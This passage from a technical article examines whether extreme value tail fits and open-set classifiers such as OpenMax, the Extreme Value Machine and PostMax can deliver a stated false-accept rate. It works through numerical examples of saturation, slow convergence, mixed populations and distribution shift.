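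A tail fitted to maximum scores is also easy to adjust for moderate growth in the gallery. If the gallery doubles in size by adding similar people, and the system scores each pair separately, the operator can replace α with α/2 in the formula. In the worked example with ξ = 0, this raises the threshold by σ ln 2, from 0.828 to 0.849.

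## Do the scores of real classifiers have the tails the theory assumes?

Extrapolating a threshold with a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) requires five assumptions. As the tail cut-off u rises, the distribution of scores above it must approach a stable limit, and u must be high enough for that limit to fit. The unknown queries must come from one population, and their scores must be independent and continuous, so that ties have probability zero. Classifiers can violate all five assumptions, and several of these violations make the rejection threshold too low.

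### Saturated and rounded scores

Most textbook distributions have a limiting tail, but a distribution that puts a lump of probability on its highest value has none. Softmax scores can have such a lump. Half-precision arithmetic, which is common on graphics processors, has no number between about 0.9995 and 1, so every probability above about 0.9998 rounds to 1. Suppose this happens to 1 in 1,000 unknown inputs. Any threshold then accepts either all of these inputs or no inputs at all, so no threshold gives a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000. An operator who fits a smooth tail to the scores below 1 may calculate a threshold for that rate, say 0.999, but the real rate will be at least ten times the target.

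Using the network's raw outputs avoids most of this. Software can calculate the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], from them without first rounding the probability p to 1, and the log-odds rank inputs in the same order as p. If the share of unknown inputs with p within d of 1 shrinks like d^β, the tail of p has shape −1/β, while the log-odds have an exponential tail, with shape zero. The correct threshold accepts the same inputs on either scale, but a fit to a finite sample may be much better on one than on the other.

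Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* that scores with a finite upper limit can still have a shape parameter of zero if they become rare fast enough near that limit.

Rounding usually does less damage than saturation. In the earlier worked example, the tail is exponential with scale 0.03, and the threshold for a rate of 1 in 100,000 is 0.828. If the system rounds scores to two decimals, a raw score of 0.825 becomes 0.83 and passes, so the actual rate is 11% above the target. Lowering the threshold to 0.82 puts the rate 54% above the target, and raising it to 0.84 puts it 21% below. Coarser rounding causes larger errors. Ties can also disrupt the fit, and Belzile and Davison mention one estimator of the shape ξ that is undefined when scores tie.

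### Slow convergence

Independent draws from a normal distribution satisfy every assumption except that u is high enough, which is why their fitted shapes are negative although the limiting shape is zero. Belzile and Davison give a formula for the local shape, which describes the tail near a given cut-off. Let r(u) be the share of scores above u divided by the probability density at u. The local scale is r(u), and the local shape is the slope of r at u. For a standard normal distribution, the slope is

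ξ(u) = u × r(u) − 1.

At the 98th percentile, u is 2.054, r(u) is 0.413 and the local shape is about −0.15. Extrapolating from there to 1 in 100,000 gives a threshold of 3.92 standard deviations instead of the correct 4.26. The real false-accept rate is then about 4.5 in 100,000. The error grows with the distance of the extrapolation:

| Target | Correct threshold | Extrapolated threshold | Real rate ÷ target |
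|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.05 | 1.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 3.56 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 3.92 | 4.5 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 4.17 | 15 |

The fitted tail ends at 4.78 standard deviations, although normal scores have no upper limit.

A maximum-likelihood fit errs somewhat less because it uses all the excesses, including those further up the tail, where the local shape is closer to zero (−0.08 at the 99.9th percentile and −0.05 at the target of 1 in 100,000). Matching the mean and variance of all the excesses over the same cut-off, as in the earlier table, gave a shape of −0.11 and an actual rate of 1.5 times the target. For some distributions, the error is in the opposite direction. The local shape of log-normal scores is positive and falls slowly towards zero, so extrapolation sets the threshold too high and rejects too many known inputs.

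Extrapolation is more accurate when each score is the maximum over a large gallery. Suppose each query's score is the highest of a million independent, normally distributed comparison scores. The top 2% of these maxima lie where single comparisons have a false match rate of about 2 in 100 million, much further into the normal tail. The local shape there is −0.03, and extrapolating to 1 in 100,000 gives a real rate of 1.1 times the target instead of 4.5 times. This improvement depends on all queries having the same score distribution.

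### Mixed populations and repeated sources

Unknown inputs are often a mixture of types. Suppose nearly all of them have standard normal scores, but 1 in 10,000 belongs to a rarer type, such as siblings of enrolled people, whose scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 5. A threshold of 4.26 gives the main type a false-accept rate of 1 in 100,000, which is the target. About 77% of the siblings score above that threshold, which raises the overall false-accept rate to 8.7 times the target. A calibration set of 10,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing no siblings, in which case no analysis of its scores can account for them.

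If a few siblings are present, the threshold may instead be too high. Their very high scores make the tail look heavy and raise the fitted shape parameter, even though siblings' scores fall off as steeply as those of other inputs. An operator who knows the types in advance can calibrate on each one separately and use the highest threshold. This keeps the overall false-accept rate within the target for any mix of those types, but requires enough data on each.

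Repeated sources mainly increase the uncertainty in the threshold. Suppose the 200 excesses in the worked example come from 50 strangers with four almost identical photographs each. They then contain about as much information as 50 independent scores, so the standard error of the threshold doubles from 0.048 to 0.096. The upper 95% limit should be 0.986, but treating the photographs as independent gives 0.907. The best estimate can be too high or too low, but an operator who relies on the 0.907 limit for safety sets the threshold too low.

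According to Belzile and Davison, early users of the method kept only the highest value in each cluster of extremes. An operator can likewise keep only the highest score from each stranger. The fitted rate is then per stranger, as in the earlier method of counting sources instead of queries.

### Fitted tails of embedding scores

Erol and colleagues study InfoNCE, a common training objective that rewards a network for scoring two views of one image above views of different images. Using one trained network, they fitted a GPD to the highest cosine similarities between different images, pooled across queries. The fitted shape parameter was −0.39, which implies that these similarities have a firm upper limit. An exponential tail fitted badly and gave positive probability to similarities above the highest possible score.

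When the shape is this negative, small errors in the threshold have a large effect on the false-accept rate. With the worked example's cut-off of 0.60, scale of 0.03 and 2% share of excesses, a shape of −0.39 gives an upper limit of 0.677. The threshold is 0.673 for a rate of 1 in 100,000 and 0.675 for 1 in a million, so an error of about 0.002 changes the rate tenfold.

One pooled fit cannot show whether every query has the same tail. In a second test, Erol and colleagues predicted which of 511 candidates was the other view of a given image. They compared the usual softmax, which corresponds to an exponential tail, with a blend of softmax and a model for bounded tails. Across three image collections and two network sizes, the best weight on the bounded model was between 0.33 and 0.50. They think this suggests that some images have tails that look bounded, while others have tails that are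 closer to exponential or ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because the test measures how well each model predicts the matching view, not how rare high scores are.

In *Web Scale on a Budget*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) wanted to predict how well a network would find other pictures of the same object among 100 million unrelated photographs, a task called instance retrieval, without processing them all. For each of 1,232 queries from the ILIAS benchmark, they compared the query with a random 5 million of these photographs and fitted a GPD to about 200 of the highest similarities. They then estimated how often an unrelated photograph would score above the correct match. Because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, they refitted with a shape of zero whenever the fitted shape was positive.

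The table gives their diagnostics for five networks. The fourth column is a rough calculation of how many positive shapes sampling error alone would produce if every query had the median shape and its excesses were independent.

| Network | Median fitted ξ | Positive ξ, reset to zero | Expected from sampling error | Fitted limit below the correct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | −0.14 | 10% | 1% | 22% |
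| DINOv3-L | −0.11 | 14% | 4% | 31% |
| PE-core-L | −0.09 | 21% | 8% | 25% |
| SigLIP-L | −0.06 | 29% | 18% | 22% |
| SigLIP2-L | −0.06 | 30% | 18% | 20% |

For every network, more of the shapes were positive than sampling error would explain. The most likely reason is that the true shape differs between queries, although near-duplicate photographs could also add noise. The median shapes are far from the −0.39 of the pooled fit. The networks, images and cut-offs all differ between the two studies, so an operator should not use a shape estimated on someone else's system.

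If the tail's shape parameter is positive over the relevant range, capping it at zero makes the rejection threshold too low. In the worked example, replacing a shape parameter of 0.1 with zero lowers the threshold from 0.942 to 0.828.

For 20% to 31% of queries, the fitted limit was below the correct match's score, so the estimated chance that any unrelated photograph outranks the match was exactly zero. This estimate may often be nearly right, since a correct match still ranked first among all 100 million photographs for 37% to 55% of ILIAS queries, depending on the network. Meivar and Avidan consider it a coarse approximation for matches that are less clearly separated. A threshold taken from such a fit would be too low if unknown inputs can score above the fitted limit.

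### Extrapolations checked against larger samples

With the 100 million photographs, Meivar and Avidan could also compare their extrapolations with actual counts. Their main measure is mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how high the correct matches rank. The true values for the five networks ranged from 0.154 to 0.266. Predictions from the 5% sample were off by 0.005 on average, while counting without a tail model overestimated mAP by 0.057.

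The individual extrapolations were much less accurate. For matches outranked by fewer than 1 in 5 million photographs, the median ratio of estimated to true rates was between 0.9 and 1.3, but the correlation between the logarithms of the two rates was only about 0.4. Averaging over roughly 6,000 correct matches cancels most of these errors, but a rejection threshold relies on a single extrapolation, so its error isn't averaged out.

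Meivar and Avidan also note that errors in the outranking rate x have only a mild effect on mAP. The same errors have a much larger effect on (1 − x)^N, the probability that none of N photographs outranks a match. The false-accept rate of a gallery search depends on the same expression, so Meivar and Avidan's small error in mAP does not imply a small error in a false-accept rate.

Varying the cut-off from the 90th to the 99th percentile of the 4,000 highest similarities barely affected the result, with average errors from 0.006 to 0.009. Sample size had a larger effect. With DINOv3, the error in mAP was 0.15 for a sample of 5,000 photographs, 0.09 for 10,000, and at most 0.011 for 50,000 or more. Meivar and Avidan say that the smaller samples cover the tail too sparsely, but every fit used about 200 excesses, so the number of excesses cannot explain the difference. Those 200 are the top 4%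 of scores in a sample of 5,000 and the top 0.4% in a sample of 50,000. The smaller samples therefore had a lower cut-off and needed a longer extrapolation, and both could have contributed to their larger errors.

Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVET*, provide evidence closer to a gallery search. They look for synthetic records that lie suspiciously close to the records used to train a generative model, which requires a model of ordinary nearest-neighbour distances. Such a distance is a maximum score with its sign reversed. They tested the fit on three image collections, two tables of personal data and a set of human genomes:

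1. Remove exact duplicates, whose distance of zero would create a lump of probability at the limit.
2. Set aside a fifth of the records, or half for the genomes.
3. Fit two extreme value curves to the small nearest-neighbour distances among the remaining records, and keep the better one.
4. Measure the distance from each held-out record to its nearest neighbour among the remaining records, and compare the share below each distance with the fitted probability.
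5. Draw a band that would contain the observed share 95% of the time if the fitted probability were correct.

They repeated the fit on ten random splits and report close agreement with extreme value theory overall. But they fitted each curve only within a chosen window, such as from the closest 0.1% to the closest 2% of distances for the image collection CIFAR-10, and from 1% to 20% for the genomes. Below the window, the held-out distances deviated from the curves, most of all for the genomes and the face collection CelebA. A rejection threshold would lie in this region, since a target rate of 1 in 10,000 is 10 times lower than the bottom of the CIFAR-10 window and 100 times lower than the bottom of the genome window.

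Mixtures also affect the choice of window. Szatkownik and colleagues typically fit the closest 1% to 20% of distances when the distribution has no separate peaks, but stop at 2% or 5% when it has several. In their theoretical argument, they treat the data as a mixture whose densest regions dominate the extreme tail.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tests extrapolated maxima on larger query sets. For each query, the researchers estimated the probability that a language model would produce an unwanted output, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They used the highest probabilities in a small set to forecast the highest in sets up to about 1,000 times larger, and the forecasts could predict when several unwanted behaviours would appear. The results support the general idea that maxima can grow predictably with sample size, but they concern output probabilities,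 so they cannot validate a rejection threshold for a different score.

### Checks on a fitted tail

An operator can start with a *quantile plot*, which sorts the k excesses in increasing order and plots the i-th excess against the fitted quantile at i/(k + 1). The points should lie near the diagonal, and a bend at the upper end indicates a poor tail fit. Erol and colleagues used such a plot to compare their two fits, and the points for the exponential fit deviated sharply from the diagonal at the upper end.

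Chance also has the most influence at the top of the plot. In the worked example, a shape of −0.2 puts the upper limit at 0.75. If the true tail is exponential, there is still a 26% chance that none of the 10,000 calibration queries scores above 0.75, so the data may not show that the limit is false. The highest-scoring inputs are also worth inspecting, because if most of them are blank images or come from one source, the single-population or independence assumption is doubtful.

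The stability check described earlier, which refits ξ at higher cut-offs, can miss slow convergence. For normal scores, the fitted ξ rose only from −0.16 for the top 10% to −0.08 for the top 0.5%. With 10,000 queries, the standard error at the higher cut-off is 0.13, so a plot of the estimates could easily look flat. The change would reach two standard errors at about 100,000 queries. Belzile and Davison automated the usual reading of these plots by choosing the lowest cut-off whose confidence interval for ξ contains all estimates from higher cut-offs. This rule tends to select very low cut-offs.

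An operator can test the extrapolation more directly with a rehearsal. With 100,000 queries, the operator can fit the tail to a random 1,000, calculate the threshold for 1 in 10,000 and count how many of the other 99,000 pass, which should be about ten. Repeating this with other random subsets shows how much the result varies. The rehearsal extrapolates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, while using all 100,000 queries to set a threshold for 1 in a million extrapolates from 1 in 100,000. Both are tenfold, but for normally distributed scores the rehearsal is the harder of the two because the tail is further from its limiting form. A rare type of high-scoring input can make the extrapolation to 1 in a million harder.

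Finally, the operator can count held-out queries above the rejection threshold. In the normal example, the extrapolated threshold of 3.92 lets through 4.5 in 100,000 instead of 1. The chance of no false accepts among 10,000 held-out queries is 64% with this threshold and 90% with the correct one, so a count of zero barely distinguishes them. Two or more false accepts would be strong evidence against the threshold, since the correct one would produce that many only 0.5% of the time. But the faulty threshold produces that many in only about 8% of tests.

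No diagnostic can confirm a rate far below one over the sample size. Suppose an operator has 20,000 unknown queries in total for calibration and checking, and a target of 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that 1 in 20,000 unknown queries is of a rare type that always passes the threshold. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of these, in which case every plot, test and estimate looks just as it would if the rare type didn't exist. Even if the other inputs meet the target exactly, the rare type raises the overall false-accept rate to six times the target. To rule out such a type, the operator needs more queries or knowledge from outside the sample about which inputs can occur and how they score.

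## Do open-set classifiers built on extreme value theory deliver a stated false-accept rate?

Several open-set classifiers contain an extreme value fit and output a number between 0 and 1, which their developers usually describe as the probability that an input belongs to a known class. Setting a threshold of 0.01 on that number does not generally let through 1% of unknown inputs, because almost all of these methods fit the extreme value distribution to known examples, while the false-accept rate depends on how unknown inputs score.

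| Method | Year | Sample behind the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-recognition | 2010 | One query's scores against entries that do not match it |
| Weibull-calibrated support vector machine | 2014 | Scores of known training examples, from the class itself and from other known classes |
| OpenMax | 2015 | Largest distances of known examples from the mean of their own class |
| Extreme Value Machine | 2015 | Half the distances from a known example to the nearest examples of other known classes |
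| GPD classifier | 2018 | Smallest distances from the new input to known examples |
| GEV classifier | 2018 | Distance from each known example to its nearest known neighbour |
| PostMax | 2024 | Maximum scores of known examples, after a correction |

These methods are old by the field's standards, but at least OpenMax is still used. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) applies it to plankton images, alongside a method based on similarity learning.

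### From non-matching scores to class membership

In *Meta-Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010) try to predict from a system's scores whether its answer to a query is correct. They list automatic threshold selection as one use. Their method treats a correct match's score as an outlier among the scores of non-matching entries, and rejects the best match if its score is not an outlier.

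Of the samples in the table, this one is closest to what is needed to set a false-accept threshold, because every gallery entry is a non-match for an unknown query. But each fit describes only one query, which supplies 1,000 scores if the gallery has 1,000 entries. A target of one false accept per 10,000 queries would then require a threshold that a non-matching score reaches about once in 10 million comparisons. Arandelović concludes that such methods cannot choose a threshold for a particular false-accept rate. Arandelović also disputes the premise that a correct match must be an outlier, arguing that faces fill the space of possible faces too smoothly for this to hold.

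Arandelović does compare the attained rate with the target, for the model of face distances described earlier and 100 enrolled people. At a target of 0.05%, the model's per-person thresholds let through 0.06% of false claims. A single threshold taken directly from the data let through 0.19%. Separate thresholds taken directly from each person's data let through 0.00%, which shows that one person's distances are a poor basis for estimating so low a rate. However, the impostors were the other enrolled people, whose training videos had supplied the distances used to fit the model.

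Later methods moved from single queries to classes. A support vector machine separates classes with a boundary and scores an input by its position relative to it. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014) introduced a Weibull-calibrated version, the W-SVM, in which the probability of class membership falls as an input moves away from known data. The Weibull distribution is the extreme value form for minima of quantities that have a lower limit, such as distances. According to the Vision and Security Technology Lab, which developed the W-SVM, it combines a probability of inclusion, a probability of exclusion and a model of the class on its own. *Multi-Class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014) describes a simpler version that estimates only inclusion.

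A benchmark built for the W-SVM uses a threshold rule that Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, repeat for their own method:

t = ½ × [1 − √(2C_T / (C_R + C_E))].

Here C_T is the number of classes used in training, C_R the number to be recognised and C_E the number in the test. With 15 known letters of the alphabet and 11 unknown ones, t is 0.072. With no unknown letters, t is zero and the system accepts everything. The rule does not use the unknown letters' scores, and it needs the number of unknown classes, which a deployed system would not have.

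### OpenMax step by step

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced the softmax layer of a neural network with one that has an extra "unknown" class. They work with the *activation vector*, the list of class outputs just before softmax:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull curve to the 20 largest distances.
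3. For a new input, take the ten classes with the highest activations. For the class ranked i-th, read from its curve F, the fitted probability of a distance no larger than the input's.
4. Multiply that class's activation by 1 − F × (10 − i)/10.
5. Add up the activation removed in step 4 and give it to the "unknown" class.
6. Apply softmax to all classes, including the new one. Reject the input if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

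(The formula printed in the paper has 1 − F in place of F in step 4. Taken literally, it would penalise inputs close to the average, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

Suppose an input to a 1,000-class network produces activations of 10 and 6 for two classes and zero for the rest. Ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 94%. If F is 0.5 for the first class and 0.9 for the second, OpenMax cuts their activations to 5.5 and 1.7 and gives the unknown class an activation of 8.8. The unknown class then has a probability of 84%, so the system rejects the input.

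An F of 0.5 means that the input lies farther from the average than about half of the 20 most distant training images. If the network classified 1,000 training images of that class correctly, roughly ten of them lie farther out than the input, and the other 99% lie closer in. F does not measure how many unknown inputs also lie closer in. Photographs of an unlisted shark species may well lie closer, and Bendale and Boult expect OpenMax to miss many unknown classes that differ only slightly from known ones.

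The method provably limits *open space risk*, the risk of labelling regions far from the training data as known. This guarantee concerns the region that the system accepts, so it still holds if most unknown inputs fall inside that region and the system accepts them.

Bendale and Boult considered rejecting inputs by the Weibull probability alone, but decided that an absolute threshold is hard to calibrate because it "depends on the unknown unknowns". Instead they tuned the threshold, the tail size and the other settings on training images plus a sample of unknown images, and chose the values with the best F-measure (a single score that combines several kinds of error). A larger tail made the system reject more unknown images but also more known ones, and a tail size of 20 gave the best balance. The procedure does not check whether the Weibull curve fits the tail.

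The test used 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial patterns that networks confidently assign to a class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. This is decent evidence that OpenMax is a better classifier, but the comparison did not include a target false-accept rate.

Ordinary methods for making a network's probabilities match its accuracy would not supply a stated false-accept rate either. *MetaMax* (2022), which presents a successor to OpenMax, points out that these methods assume every input belongs to a known class, and cites evidence that they perform poorly when some inputs do not.

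### The Extreme Value Machine

OpenMax describes how far a class extends from its centre. Rudd and colleagues describe instead how close other classes come to each training example:

1. Take one training example and measure its distance to the training examples of all other classes.
2. Halve these distances. Each half-distance is where a boundary midway between the two examples would lie.
3. Fit a Weibull curve to the smallest half-distances, which gives a scale λ and a shape κ for this example.
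4. Repeat for every training example, then drop those that others of the same class already cover.
5. For a new input at distance d from a training example, compute the *probability of inclusion*, exp[−(d/λ)^κ].
6. Give each class the highest probability of inclusion among its examples, and accept the input if the best class reaches the threshold.

With λ = 1 and κ = 5, the probability of inclusion is 0.97 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at 1 and 0.01 at 1.36. A threshold of 0.01 therefore accepts everything within 1.36 of that example. The system accepts every unknown input if they all lie at a distance of 1.2 from the example, and none if they all lie at a distance of 2 from it and even farther from the other examples. The fit is the same in both cases because it depends only on known classes.

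The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) calls the method theoretically sound, and extreme value theory does give a Weibull form for minimum distances under suitable conditions. But the theory does not determine how many distances to fit. Rudd and colleagues chose the number by *cross-class validation*, which treats some known classes as unknown and keeps the setting that works best. This gave 75 distances for the letters, or 0.5% of the training set, and 33,998 for photographs from ImageNet, or about half the training set in the first batch.

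They acknowledge that treating half the data as extreme values is surprising, but argue that boundary points can lie in many more directions in a 4,096-dimensional space than in the 16-dimensional space of the letters. However, the curve describes a one-dimensional list of distances, and the limit theorem concerns the lower end of that list, so a setting that classifies well may still describe the tail poorly.

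Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, raise several further objections. The Weibull fit sets the lower limit of the distances at zero, which is wrong if a gap separates two classes. It also uses the smallest values in a single sample, which calls for the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) rather than the theorem about maxima. They also object to cross-class validation, because known classes need not resemble unknown ones.

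Their main objection concerns a known class that lies far from all the others. The Extreme Value Machine gives that class's examples wide margins, so it assigns to the class any unknown input that lands in the empty space around it. They simulated three known classes in two dimensions and an unknown class that was relatively near one of them but clearly separate, which should be an easy problem. The Extreme Value Machine reached an AUROC of 0.853, while their own two methods reached 0.997 and 0.999.

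### Why the scores can still be useful

Normalising scores class by class can improve the ranking of inputs even if the result is not a false-accept rate. Suppose the examples of class A lie within 1 unit of their average and those of class B within 3. An input 1.5 units from the class average is an outlier for A but ordinary for B. A single distance threshold cannot treat both correctly, but a separate curve for each class can. Bendale and Boult say they fit one curve per class because activation vectors vary much more in some classes than in others.

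Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) found a similar benefit for faces in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*. The Extreme Value Machine did better than plain cosine similarity when the system only had to decide whether two images showed the same person. They attribute this to distances following different distributions for different people. An operator can threshold any such score like any other, using unknown queries to set the threshold.

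### A stated rate for the other error

Vignotto and Engelke's *GEV classifier* lets the operator specify a false-reject rate α, rather than a false-accept rate. It fits a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the distances between each training example and its nearest neighbour. It rejects a new input if the distance to its nearest training example falls in the top fraction α of the fitted distribution.

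The *GPD classifier* fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the smallest distances between the new input and the training examples. If the input lies among known data with p features, the estimated shape parameter tends to −1/p as the data grow. If there is a gap around the input, the estimate tends to zero. The classifier rejects inputs whose estimated shape is too close to zero or that lie where known examples are too sparse. To set both limits, it treats each training example in turn as a new input and allows each test to reject a share α/2 of these examples.

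In both methods, α limits the share of known inputs that the system rejects. Lowering α from 1% to 0.01% would therefore make the system accept more unknown inputs, not fewer.

The tests were also too small to show low false-accept rates. On records of thyroid patients, with healthy people as the known class, the GPD classifier had an AUROC of 0.931 and the GEV classifier 0.897, compared with 0.912 for a standard one-class method. Only 250 sick patients served as unknowns. Even if a classifier had accepted none of them, the 95% upper bound on its false-accept rate would be 1.2% by the rule of three.

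### PostMax

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, fit a single curve for all classes. Their method starts from the highest *logit*, the network's raw class output, and from the feature vector out of which the network computes its logits:

1. Run the 1.28 million ImageNet training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
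2. Divide each image's highest logit by the length of its feature vector.
3. Fit a GPD to all of the resulting values.
4. For a new input, compute the same ratio and look up the fitted share of training values at or below it. Accept the input if this share reaches the threshold.

If the curve fitted well and new images scored like the training images, a threshold of 0.01 would reject 1% of the known inputs that the network classifies correctly, which is again a false-reject rate.

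The theorem behind the GPD applies to values above a high cut-off, but Cruz and colleagues fit the whole sample. They suggest the smallest correct logit in training as a possible cut-off, and count not having to choose a tail size as an advantage. A GPD is a poor model for a whole sample of scores because its density can only fall, rise or stay level across its range, whereas we would expect the scores of a well-trained classifier to peak in the middle. Even a good fit to the upper tail would describe the most clearly recognisable known images, not the highest-scoring unknown ones.

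The method's better results also cannot come from the fit. The fitted curve never decreases, so applying it to every score cannot reverse the order of any two inputs, though it can create ties outside its range, where it is flat. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order, so the improvement over the plain highest logit must come from the division in step 2.

An example in the paper is consistent with this. For 20 images of one ImageNet class, the average feature length was 3.48, compared with 5.26 to 5.92 for unknown images that the network assigned to that class. The average ratio of logit to feature length was 2.64 for the known images and 1.49 to 1.84 for the unknown ones. Multiplying these averages gives estimated raw logits of about 9 for the known images and 8 to 10 for the unknown ones, so the two groups were barely distinguishable before the division.

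The main paper gives no figures that separate the effect of the division from that of the fit. Cruz and colleagues varied the normalisation in an ablation but reported the results in a supplement. Their main comparison still gives some idea of what the division contributes, because one baseline is the highest logit without the division. The table shows FPR95 for Hiera-H, an image network from Meta.

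| Unknown images | Highest softmax probability | Highest logit | PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 37% | 36% | 21% |
| OpenImage-O | 49% | 49% | 25% |
| Textures | 47% | 42% | 32% |
| SUN | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| Places | 60% | 61% | 49% |
| ImageNet-21K-P Easy | 64% | 64% | 50% |
| NINCO | 62% | 61% | 58% |

The gain is large for some sets and small for NINCO. It may not carry over to other networks. Earlier studies of small image collections found that unknown inputs had shorter feature vectors than known ones, and in that case the division would make the scores worse. A system that accepts 21% of unknown inputs is also still far from a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000.

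### A threshold tested on other unknowns

The evaluation protocol in the same paper is arguably more useful than the classifier. Instead of setting the threshold on the test data, Cruz and colleagues choose it on known validation images and one set of surrogate unknowns, then apply it unchanged to other unknowns. The threshold they choose maximises

w × (share of known inputs accepted with the right label) + (1 − w) × (share of unknown inputs rejected),

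where w is usually the proportion of known images in the data. They call the result on the test data *operational open-set accuracy*.

This target makes the threshold depend on the proportion of unknown inputs, which a limit on false accepts does not. Cruz and colleagues argue that most open-set applications are not security-sensitive and do not need very low false-accept rates, and that engineers usually know roughly how many unknown inputs to expect. Their argument seems reasonable for sorting holiday photographs but not for unlocking a door.

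In the main test, the surrogates were 9,800 images from ImageNet-21K-P Hard, whose classes resemble the known ones. With these surrogates, PostMax had the highest accuracy of the five methods on all seven sets of other unknowns. Using Hiera-H, it was correct on 81.8% of the test that combined 10,000 known images with 50,000 from the "Easy" set. The paper does not list the false-accept rate, but the accuracy puts bounds on it. If w follows the number of test images, there were 10,920 errors, so the system accepted between 1.8% of the unknown images (if it got every known image wrong) and 21.8% (if it got none wrong).

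A second test used the "Easy" set as surrogates and the "Hard" set as one of the test sets. On the hard unknowns, PostMax was no longer more accurate than the highest softmax probability. It scored 63.4% against 67.3% with Hiera-H, and 64.7% against 67.2% with a second network, ConvNeXtV2-H. By the same calculation, PostMax with Hiera-H accepted at least 24% of the hard unknown images.

PostMax still ranked these images better than softmax did. With Hiera-H, its AUROC was 77%, compared with 73% for softmax, and its FPR95 was 68%, compared with 73%. The loss of accuracy therefore probably comes from the threshold, which transferred less well from easy to hard unknowns than the softmax threshold did. Cruz and colleagues regard the hard set as more a problem of telling similar categories apart than a typical open-set problem, but an operator cannot count on unknown inputs being typical.

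An operator could also use the protocol to limit false accepts by setting the threshold from the highest surrogate scores instead of maximising accuracy. The 9,800 surrogates could then support a false-accept rate of about 1 in 3,300 with 95% confidence, but only for unknown inputs that resemble the surrogates.

### Faces at the lowest measured rates

Günther and colleagues tested the Extreme Value Machine on face identification, enrolling 602 people with three photographs each. The unknown queries were 1,334 photographs of people who were in the training data but not enrolled, and 4,069 of people the system had never seen. They used the Weibull curves only to compute scores. They then set the threshold from the highest score each unknown query received, so the false-accept rate came from counting the unknown queries that passed it.

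When the unknown people were not in the training data, the Extreme Value Machine identified more enrolled people than cosine similarity at almost every false-accept rate. Linear discriminant analysis did about as well as the Extreme Value Machine when the unknown people were in the training data, but its performance dropped sharply at low false-accept rates when they were not.

At a false-accept rate of 1 in 100, the Extreme Value Machine identified only about 60% of the enrolled people. In an example from Günther and colleagues, an airport camera that checks 100 people a minute against a list of criminals would raise a false alarm every minute and miss 40% of the criminals. The researchers chose the method's settings on the test data, so the result is slightly optimistic, although they report that other settings made little difference.

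At false-accept rates below 1 in 1,000, often no threshold could be computed, and the paper warns that results in that range may not be meaningful. Among 4,069 strangers, a rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to about four false accepts. Some settings also gave many unknown faces a probability of exactly 1, so no threshold could separate them from the enrolled people. Softmax scores saturate in the same way, but here the extreme value curve itself caused the saturation.

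## What happens when unknown inputs differ from those used for calibration?

A classifier's false-accept rate depends on the population of unknown inputs, so it can change when that population changes, even if the classifier, the gallery and the rejection threshold stay the same. As with demographic groups, the overall rate is the average of the rates for each type of unknown input, weighted by each type's share of the queries.

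Suppose an operator has correctly set the threshold for a false-accept rate of 1 in 100,000. Later, one unknown query in 10,000 closely resembles a known class, and the system accepts half of these look-alikes. They add 5 false accepts per 100,000 unknown queries, and the other queries still contribute about 1, so the rate rises to about 6 in 100,000.

Recalibrating on 10,000 queries from the new mixture may not help because, as in the earlier example with siblings, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no look-alike. A tail fit would then give roughly the old threshold, even though look-alikes cause five sixths of the false accepts. With 30,000 queries, the chance of at least one look-alike is 95%, but one high score gives little information about how often look-alikes are accepted.

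Replacing a share ε of the unknown queries can raise the false-accept rate by at most ε. Replacing one query in 10,000 can therefore raise a rate of 5% only to 5.01%, but it can raise a rate of 1 in 100,000 elevenfold. To keep the rate below twice a target of 1 in 100,000, an operator who knows nothing about the new queries would have to be sure that fewer than 1 in 100,000 queries had been replaced.

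### A different mix of familiar unknowns

If the calibration set contains every type and only the shares change, the operator can correct the threshold by reweighting. Each calibration query gets a weight w, the new share of its type divided by the old share. Split conformal calibration then accepts a query x if

[w(x) + total weight of calibration queries scoring at least S(x)] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration queries] ≤ α.

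According to Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Tibshirani and colleagues introduced such weights for changes in the inputs, and Podkopaev and Ramdas extended them to changes in class proportions. Pasche and colleagues applied a similar idea to tail extrapolation with their seasonal weights for river flow.

Reweighting calibration data cannot make up for missing data in the tail. Suppose a calibration set of 100,000 strangers includes 800 from the same region as the people enrolled. At the threshold that gives an overall false-accept rate of 1 in 100,000, the system accepts 1 in 1,000 of these locals and 2 in a million of everyone else. If the share of locals rises from 0.8% to 5%, the overall rate rises to 5.2 in 100,000.

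Each local then gets a weight of 6.25. Even when a new local outscores the whole calibration set, the fraction in the rule is 6.25 in 100,000, which is above the target, so the rule rejects every local. The rule could start accepting locals with about 625,000 calibration queries in the old proportions. Collecting another 4,200 locals would have the same effect with far fewer queries.

The rule also needs the new query's weight. Image quality or the camera used may be clear from the query itself, but a stranger's region may not be. When the type is unclear, the operator can use the largest weight for every query, which is safe because it can only raise the fraction. The operator still has to know the type of each calibration query and the new shares. A type missing from the calibration set has an old share of zero and therefore no finite weight, so reweighting can't correct for new kinds of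 unknown input.

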